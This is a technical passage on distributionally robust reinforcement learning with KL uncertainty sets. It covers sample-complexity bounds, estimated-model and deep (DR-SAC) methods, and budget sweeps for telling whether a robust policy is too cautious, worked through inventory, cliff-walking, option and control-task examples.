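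The agent can keep running averages instead of using a batch. For each state-action pair, it averages exp(−V/β) over its visits, and also V exp(−V/β), which it uses to decide whether to raise or lower β. It takes the logarithm of the running average, so the one-sample problem doesn't arise. The averages must adapt faster than β, and β faster than Q, because each depends on quantities that are still changing. If the designer sets a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, β doesn't change and the agent needs only the average of exp(−V/β).

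Liang and co-workers proposed a single-trajectory method in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, the proof shows that the method eventually converges but gives no bound on how many samples it needs. That number could be large in practice, because the agent learns about a state-action pair only by visiting it. A cautious agent may also stop trying the actions whose risks it most needs to measure.

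### Estimating the model first

The alternative is robust value iteration on an estimated model. The agent draws a fixed number of samples for each state-action pair, stores the observed frequencies, and uses them to make repeated passes of the exact robust update until the table stops changing. These passes take computing time but no new samples. At γ = 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, the formula in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* gives 96 passes.

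This method has the batch bias too, but all the data go into one batch. Suppose an agent can draw 100,000 samples per pair. Using them in 1,000 updates of 100 samples each gives the bias of a batch of 100, while estimating a model from all of them gives the bias of a batch of 100,000.

The table compares the proven sample bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Each bound is the table entry times |S||A|/ε², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted error.

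| Method | Bound, times \|S\|\|A\|/ε² | Budgets covered |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel, g below ½ | None | All |
| Multilevel, g between ½ and ¾ | 1/((1−γ)⁵ p_min⁶ δ⁴) | 1 − e^(−δ) ≤ p_min/2 |
| Mini-batch | 1/((1−γ)⁵ p_min³) | δ < p_min/24 |
| Variance-reduced | 1/((1−γ)⁴ p_min³) | δ < p_min/24 |
| Capped multilevel | 1/((1−γ)⁵ p_min²) | All |
| Estimated model | 1/((1−γ)⁴ p_min) | All |

Li and colleagues proved the last bound for s-rectangular sets. It is better than the capped multilevel bound by a factor of 1/(p_min(1−γ)), which is 100 when both p_min and 1−γ are 0.1.

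These bounds show how the required number of samples grows, but they are far too loose for planning data collection. Li and colleagues also give a version with explicit constants. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.1, it requires about 78 million samples per state-action pair to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 1 in values that can't exceed 10. A designer can get a more useful figure by training on half the samples, then on all of them, and checking how much the Q-values and the policy change.

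An estimated model lets the designer solve the problem again at another δ without drawing new samples, whereas the model-free algorithms above would have to repeat the whole simulation. Choosing δ usually means comparing several values, so an estimated model is the better choice whenever the table fits in memory. Memory is the usual objection to estimating a model, but a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 samples per state-action pair needs at most a million stored counts, which an ordinary computer can easily hold.

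### How the cost depends on the budget

A larger budget can make the robust value more sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. The table shows this for an action with a nominal failure rate of 1%. The third column shows how much the worst-case failure rate changes if the agent estimates the nominal rate at 1.1% instead of 1%. The last column shows how many samples the agent needs to estimate the worst-case rate as accurately as it could at δ = 0.

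| Budget δ | Worst-case failure rate | Effect of the error, in percentage points | Samples needed, relative to δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.33 | 11 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.87 | 77 |
| 3 | 77% | 1.3 | 175 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | Enough to see one failure |

At δ = 5, the update has collapsed.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* proves bounds with the same pattern for whole MDPs when the rewards are known and the model is estimated. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. The table shows how many are enough for the robust problem, again without constants and logarithms.

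| Budget | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| δ below both (1−γ)² and p_min | The ordinary number |
| Larger δ, up to 1 | Ordinary number × (1 + min{e^(δ/p_min), √δ/p_min, 1/p_min} + √δ/(1−γ)) |
| δ from 1 to log(1/p_min) | Ordinary number × (1/p_min + e^δ/(1−γ)) |
| δ of log(1/p_min) or more | \|S\|\|A\|/p_min |

With γ = 0.9 and p_min = 1%, the bound is about 36 times the ordinary number of samples at δ = 0.1, 130 times at δ = 1 and 300 times at δ = 3. The factor e^δ makes sense because the adversary can concentrate on the worst fraction e^(−δ) of outcomes, so only about that fraction of the samples may carry the information the agent needs. At δ = 3, the fraction is 5%.

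In the worst-path regime, where δ is at least log(1/p_min), the permitted error ε and the discount factor no longer affect the sample bound, because only the list of possible next states matters. If a table contains 1,000 outcomes across its state-action pairs, each with a 1% probability, about 990 draws per pair give a 95% chance of seeing all of them. Training may therefore need far fewer samples once δ crosses the threshold, but only because the agent no longer distinguishes common disasters from rare ones. If a run at a larger budget needs far fewer samples, the designer should check whether its updates have collapsed to the worst possible next state.

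The paper also proves lower bounds on the number of samples any algorithm needs on the hardest problems. Between δ = 1−γ and the collapse threshold, one of these bounds is the ordinary number of samples times δe^δ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, that is about 270 times the ordinary number, so some of the extra samples are unavoidable. At moderate budgets, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For γ = 0.9, p_min = 1% and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 36 times the ordinary number and the lower bound is about 1.1 times, so the number of samples needed at a commonly used budget is still uncertain.

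### Why some bounds do not mention δ

The 2024 bounds for the mini-batch and variance-reduced algorithms apply only when δ is below p_min/24. Since p_min is at most ½ unless every outcome is certain, δ must be below about 0.02, where e^δ is practically 1. The bounds are therefore consistent with growth in e^δ, even though they contain no δ.

Li and colleagues' bound also has no δ, and it covers every budget. It includes a factor of 1/p_min, and e^δ stays below 1/p_min until the update collapses. Their bound is therefore large enough for the budget that needs the most samples, while the 2026 bounds show how the number of samples needed can rise towards it.

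The 2023 bound, by contrast, grows as the budget δ shrinks. It contains a factor of 1/δ⁴, so halving δ multiplies the bound by 16, even though the problem is getting closer to ordinary Q-learning. Wang and colleagues suspected that this factor came from their proof, and their 2024 analysis removed it. In a test with two equally likely next states, the number of samples needed levelled off once δ fell below about 0.01.

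In that test, larger budgets needed fewer samples, which matches the sensitivity calculation above. When each outcome has a probability of ½, an estimation error of one percentage point changes the worst-case probability by about 0.93 points at δ = 0.1 and 0.6 points at δ = 0.5. Rare outcomes are therefore the reason a large budget can require many more samples, and a problem without them may be no harder to learn with robust Q-learning than with ordinary Q-learning.

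### Deep versions

A Q-table can't represent a robot whose joint angles and motor forces vary continuously. *DR-SAC* (ICLR 2026) adapts the method to such problems and learns from a fixed dataset without a simulator. It builds on soft actor-critic, which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate Q-values, and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random to encourage exploration. *DR-SAC* replaces the expected next value, including this bonus, with its worst case over a KL ball.

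In a continuous problem, the dataset rarely contains the same state and action twice, so each pair usually has only one recorded next state. A worst case estimated directly from that single sample would reduce to the ordinary target. *DR-SAC* avoids this by training a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new examples resembling its data. The agent uses it to generate several next states for each recorded pair and computes the worst case from those.

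Searching for the best β separately for every state and action would also be slow. *DR-SAC* uses the whole dataset at once to train a function that returns a value of β for a given state and action. Training took over 80% less time than with robust fitted Q-iteration, an earlier deep method that uses total variation balls.

The paper proves that its underlying procedure converges to the best robust policy, but the proof assumes a finite number of actions and exact updates. The guarantee does not apply to the version that engineers would run, which has continuous actions and approximate networks. The sample bounds in the tables above do not apply to it either, because they depend on the number of states and actions and on a smallest positive probability, which a continuous distribution generally does not have.

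Two estimation errors also make the budget a less precise control on the agent's caution. A poor choice of β makes the estimated worst-case value too low, while a small number of generated next states makes it too high on average. Both errors may vary across states, so two *DR-SAC* agents with the same δ can differ in caution. A designer can measure the second error by generating ten times as many next states for some recorded state-action pairs and seeing how much the targets fall.

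The KL ball is now centred on the autoencoder's output, so if the network never generates a fall that appears in the data, the adversary can't make that fall more likely at any budget. Before training the policy, the designer should generate many next states from situations that preceded recorded failures and check that failures appear about as often as they do in the data.

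## Testing whether a trained policy is too cautious

People call a robust policy conservative for three different reasons, and only one of them can justify a smaller budget.

A low robust value doesn't by itself show that a policy is too cautious. A robust value is a worst case, so it should be lower than the return the designer expects. For example, the machine that earns 1 per step until it fails has a robust value of 11 at δ = 0.1 and a value of 50 under the nominal model. The agent has only one action, so it behaves the same way at every budget and still earns 50 on average if the environment doesn't change.

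The policy may avoid variable outcomes. This doesn't lower its average reward if the steadier action has as high a mean, as when an agent chooses a certain reward of 9 over a gamble with a mean of 9.

A robust policy may earn less than an ordinary one in the nominal environment. That loss can be worth accepting in exchange for protection against shifts. The policy is too cautious if policies trained with smaller budgets do at least as well under every shift the designer considers plausible.

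### Sweeping the budget

A designer can look for excess caution by training at several budgets and testing every policy in the same environments:

1. Before training, list the plausible shifts and calculate the size of each in nats.
2. Train at δ = 0 and at budgets that rise by a factor of about three, such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on up to 3. Keep the data, code and training time the same.
3. Freeze each policy and measure its return in the nominal environment and under each shift.
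4. Find the largest budget whose policy beats those of all smaller budgets under at least one plausible shift. Any larger budget that lowers the nominal return is too large.

Each budget δ should be a constant multiple of the previous one, because many policies change at small values that an evenly spaced grid from 0.1 to 1 would miss.

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions. The first gives a reward of 10 but fails 10% of the time, the second gives 8.5 but fails 2% of the time, and the third always gives 7.5. A failed action gives a reward of 0. The designer thinks failure rates could double or triple.

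| Budget δ | Action chosen | Return if nothing changes | If failure rates double | If failure rates triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | 10% failure | 9.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.1 | 2% failure | 8.33 | 8.16 | 7.99 |
| 0.3 to 3 | Sure 7.5 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

Budgets of 0.3 and above are too large because they make the policy choose the sure action, which earns less than the 2% action in all three environments. A policy trained with a budget of 0.1 earns 0.67 less than one trained with 0.03 if nothing changes, but 0.16 more if failure rates double and 0.99 more if they triple.

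On a finer grid, the agent switches to the sure action at a budget of about 0.116 nats. Tripling a 10% failure rate takes 0.154 nats, so a budget just large enough to allow that is already too large. It also lets the adversary raise the other action's failure rate from 2% to almost 14%, nearly seven times its nominal value. The designer could fix this by giving that action its own budget of 0.027 nats, enough to triple its failure rate.

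The tests need enough runs to tell the policies apart. If failure rates double, the two risky actions differ by 0.16, and detecting that reliably takes about 3,000 runs of each. With 50 runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6. For a small problem, the designer can avoid this noise by calculating each policy's value exactly from the transition probabilities. It also helps to leave a few shifts out of the sweep and test only the chosen policy on them, since a budget chosen for its results on one set of tests will usually do worse on another.

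### The inventory test at δ = 1

The shop that Liu and colleagues studied is small enough for exact calculation. It pays 3 for each order, 1 a day for each unsold unit and 2 for each lost sale, and discounts future costs at γ = 0.9. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10.

The ordinary policy restocks to 8 units when stock falls to 2 or fewer, and the robust one restocks to 7 when stock falls to 4 or fewer. The robust policy restocks to a lower level but orders more often, on about 75% of days compared with 56%, so a cautious policy doesn't always order less often.

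To test the policies, Liu and colleagues made two neighbouring demand levels more likely than the rest, at four strengths that come to 0.09, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.50 nats. They plotted average costs over 2,000 runs and concluded that the robust policy did better when demand was concentrated around 5 to 7. The table gives each policy's exact expected cost at the strongest shift, starting with no stock.

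| Demand concentrated on | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| 4 and 5 | 51.5 | 56.4 |
| 5 and 6 | 54.7 | 51.1 |
| 6 and 7 | 51.6 | 46.5 |
| 7 and 8 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| 8 and 9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| 9 and 10 | 63.9 | 72.1 |

The robust policy costs about 3% more when demand doesn't shift. It saves up to 10% in the two cases Liu and colleagues point to, but it costs more in the other eight, by up to 20%. Its highest cost is 72.1, compared with 63.9 for the ordinary policy. At the weakest shift, its savings in the two favourable cases shrink to 0.3 and 1.1.

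The likely cause is that rewards and transitions have separate balls, which let the adversary combine low demand today with an empty shop tomorrow. Extra units then appear to add storage costs without reducing future orders. Lowering δ would shrink this error, but using a single ball around the demand distribution would remove it.

Liu and colleagues trained at only one positive budget, so their test can't show at what budget a policy becomes too cautious. A sweep would add policies trained at budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 to the table, along with shifts of up to 1 nat. If the policy trained at 0.1 did at least as well as the one trained at 1 in every row, a budget of 1 would be too large for these shifts.

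### Warning signs in a single agent

Some signs of an oversized budget appear without a sweep, though each can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| β is zero for many state-action pairs | Only one next state is possible, or all of them have the same value | Count only pairs whose next states differ in value, and give more weight to pairs the policy uses often |
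| Experts find the worst-case model absurd | The absurd part doesn't affect any decision | Rule out that change, retrain and see whether the policy changes |
| Several actions tie | The actions really are equally good | Compare their values under the nominal model |
| Values are close to the lowest possible | Every action leads to a bad result | Look at the differences between actions |
| The agent refuses to act | Every action does more harm than good | Force the best refused action and measure its return, with and without the shifts |

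An update can come close to collapse while β is still positive. In the gamble worth 10 or 0, the bad state's probability is 95% when β is 1.9. A designer should therefore also check pairs where β is less than about a fifth of the spread in next-state values.

In continuous problems, a single worst value usually has zero probability, so in theory β never reaches zero. *DR-SAC*, however, computes the worst case from m generated next states. If one of these states is worse than all the others, β reaches zero once δ reaches log m, or about 1.6 with five states, and the update then uses only that state's value. Generating more states raises this threshold.

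The designer can show experts the worst-case model by simulating whole runs with the adversary's reweighted probabilities. An 8% chance of failure per step may look reasonable, but an engineer will notice that simulated machines last about 12 steps when real ones last 100. If the rewards have their own ball, the experts should see both worst cases together so that they can spot contradictions like the one in the inventory problem.

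The designer should reshape the set if experts object to one impossible combination, and lower δ if they find every change too large.

Inaction alone doesn't prove that the budget is too large. In the Michigan voter test, the most cautious policy sent almost no letters, which reduced its performance very little. The same inaction would be a serious failure if one of the letters had a large, well-measured benefit.

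### Excess caution or poor training

An undertrained or noisy Q-function can cause the same symptoms. For example, *DR-SAC* reports that cutting the optimisation steps per update in robust fitted Q-iteration from 1,000 to 100, 10 or 5 sharply reduced the agent's return in an unchanged lunar-landing simulator. The simplest check is to train at δ = 0 with the same code and data. If that agent also does badly in the nominal environment, the budget isn't the main problem.

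The designer should also train several agents at each budget with different random seeds. If policies trained at the same budget differ as much as those trained at neighbouring budgets, the differences across the sweep are mostly noise. Liu and colleagues averaged the Q-tables from five runs and got the same robust policy at all four settings of their sampling method, so noise probably doesn't explain the shop's unusual orders.

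Errors in the worst-case calculation are harder to spot because they don't average out. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2024) warn in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the neural version of their method may not find the best dual variable, which plays the role of β. Any inaccurate search for β makes the targets too low. The designer can check for this by solving the worst case accurately for a sample of state-action pairs and seeing whether the targets rise. Small batches make the targets too high, which can hide a budget that is too large.

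If a robust policy beats the ordinary one in the nominal environment, either the ordinary agent hadn't finished training or the test used a different measure from the one it was trained for. A fully trained ordinary policy is by definition optimal in that environment on its training measure.

### Cliff-walking

This happened in an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of the few that compare several budgets. A robot crosses a small grid beside water, earning 5 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for falling in. With probability p, wind moves it in a random direction. They trained policies at p = 0.5 with budgets of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, then tested them at values of p up to 0.9.

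The robust policies took a longer route, farther from the water. A budget of 1 did best when p was 0.6 to 0.8, and 1.5 did best when p was 0.9. These budgets are for the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which includes chi-square and approaches KL as a limit, so they aren't in nats.

If the wind is equally likely to blow in each of four directions, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 is a shift of about 0.18 nats. The shift is about the same size on the Cressie–Read scale, so the best budgets were roughly eight or more times larger than the shifts they guarded against. However, the robust policies also beat the ordinary one at p = 0.5, where the ordinary policy should have been optimal, so these results support large budgets less strongly than they seem to.

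The discount factor may explain this result. Training used γ = 0.9 per step, which penalises longer routes. If the test added up rewards without discounting, it had no such penalty, and a large budget may have helped by cancelling the effect of a discount that was too strong for the test. Rerunning the test with discounted returns would show whether this is the reason. Until then, the result is weak evidence for budgets of 1 or more.

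Liang and colleagues also trained an agent with a contamination set, trying values of its radius R from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. It did about as well as the ordinary agent in most tests and worse in some, which they attribute to excessive conservatism. But this set multiplies the expected next value by 1 − R and adds about the same amount for every action, so it acts much like a lower discount factor (0.81 at R = 0.1). The agent may be losing reward because it is short-sighted, even though its low predicted values make it look cautious.

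### Options and gambling

Liang and colleagues ran a second sweep on an American put option, which lets its holder collect 100 minus an asset's price at any time before the option expires. The price rises or falls by 2% at each step. They compared budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, again on the Cressie–Read scale, over 5,000 test runs per setting. The ordinary policy did best when the chance of a rise was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. The robust policies did clearly better at 0.6 and 0.7, where the price tends to rise, which lowers the holder's payoff.

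If the nominal chance is 0.5, as in other papers that use this problem, the shifts to 0.3 and 0.7 are both 0.08 nats from it, but robustness is useful only for the shift to 0.7. A test with only harmful shifts would have missed what the robust policies lose when prices move in the holder's favour.

Caution makes the option holder exercise sooner. Suppose the price is 98.5 and one step remains. Exercising now pays 1.50. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, waiting is worth 1.65 after discounting by a factor of 0.95. A KL budget of 0.1 nats lets the adversary raise the probability of a rise to 72%, which reduces the value of waiting to 0.92. The robust agent therefore exercises immediately.

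Other studies of the same problem also find benefits from robustness, but they don't settle which budgets are too large:

- *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that robust policies earned "more stable" rewards across environments. A policy can be more stable and still earn less in all of them.
- *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) varies the chance of a rise from 0.15 to 0.85, a shift of up to 0.27 nats. Its method was more robust than an ordinary one at every budget tried.
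- *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) finds that its penalty-based method matches a robust method with a hard limit "for appropriate values" of the penalty and the budget. This means that the comparison depends on tuning both.

The gambler's problem shows more clearly how the policy depends on a KL budget. In *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a gambler can make up to 50 bets on heads to reach a balance of 50, and the nominal chance of heads is 60%. The ordinary policy is best when the chance is 60%, while policies with larger budgets win more often when it is 50% or less.

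A KL budget of 0.02 nats is enough for the adversary to make the coin fair. With a larger budget, the worst-case coin favours the house. A classic result in probability is that the gambler should then make large bets, because the house's advantage adds up over a long series of small ones. The table shows the chance of reaching 50 from a balance of 25.

| Chance of heads | One bet of 25 | Repeated bets of 5 |
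|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | About 85% |
| 40% | 40% | About 11% |

The robust gambler therefore makes larger bets than the ordinary one. This is a sensible precaution if the coin might be unfavourable, but too cautious if the designer is sure it isn't. Raising the budget further should make little difference until it reaches about 0.92, when the adversary can make tails certain. Every bet is then worth nothing, so all the actions tie.

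### Control tasks

*DR-SAC* searched over KL budgets in five simulated control tasks. It reports the budget with the best overall robustness in each task, but not the returns for the budgets it rejected.

| Task | Budgets tried | Budget kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cart-pole | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Lunar lander | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Robot arm (Reacher) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
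| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |

Reporting only the best budgets hides how much a poor choice would have reduced performance. In the lunar lander, the best budget was the smallest one tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. In cart-pole, every agent trained until it reached the maximum score of 500 in the unchanged environment. This makes the comparison under shifts fairer, but the test therefore can't show any loss of nominal return.

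The gains at the chosen budgets are sometimes large. With engine power changed by 20%, the robust lander scored 240 and every other method scored below 180. On the running robot, *DR-SAC* kept its average return above 6,300 when damping in the back joints changed by up to 50%, while the ordinary agent's return fell below 5,950. If the authors chose each budget using the same kinds of change, these figures probably overstate the gain under other kinds.

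The comparison with robust fitted Q-iteration is also flawed because, in cart-pole, lunar lander and Reacher, *DR-SAC* uses the same numerical radius for both methods, even though its own method uses KL and robust fitted Q-iteration uses total variation. At a radius of 0.75, a KL adversary can raise a 10% failure rate to 60%, while a total variation adversary can raise it to 85% and can also add outcomes missing from the data. Liang and colleagues also use one radius for their own method and robust fitted Q-iteration. Robust fitted Q-iteration may therefore have done poorly partly because its radius was too large, and a fair test would tune each method's radius separately.
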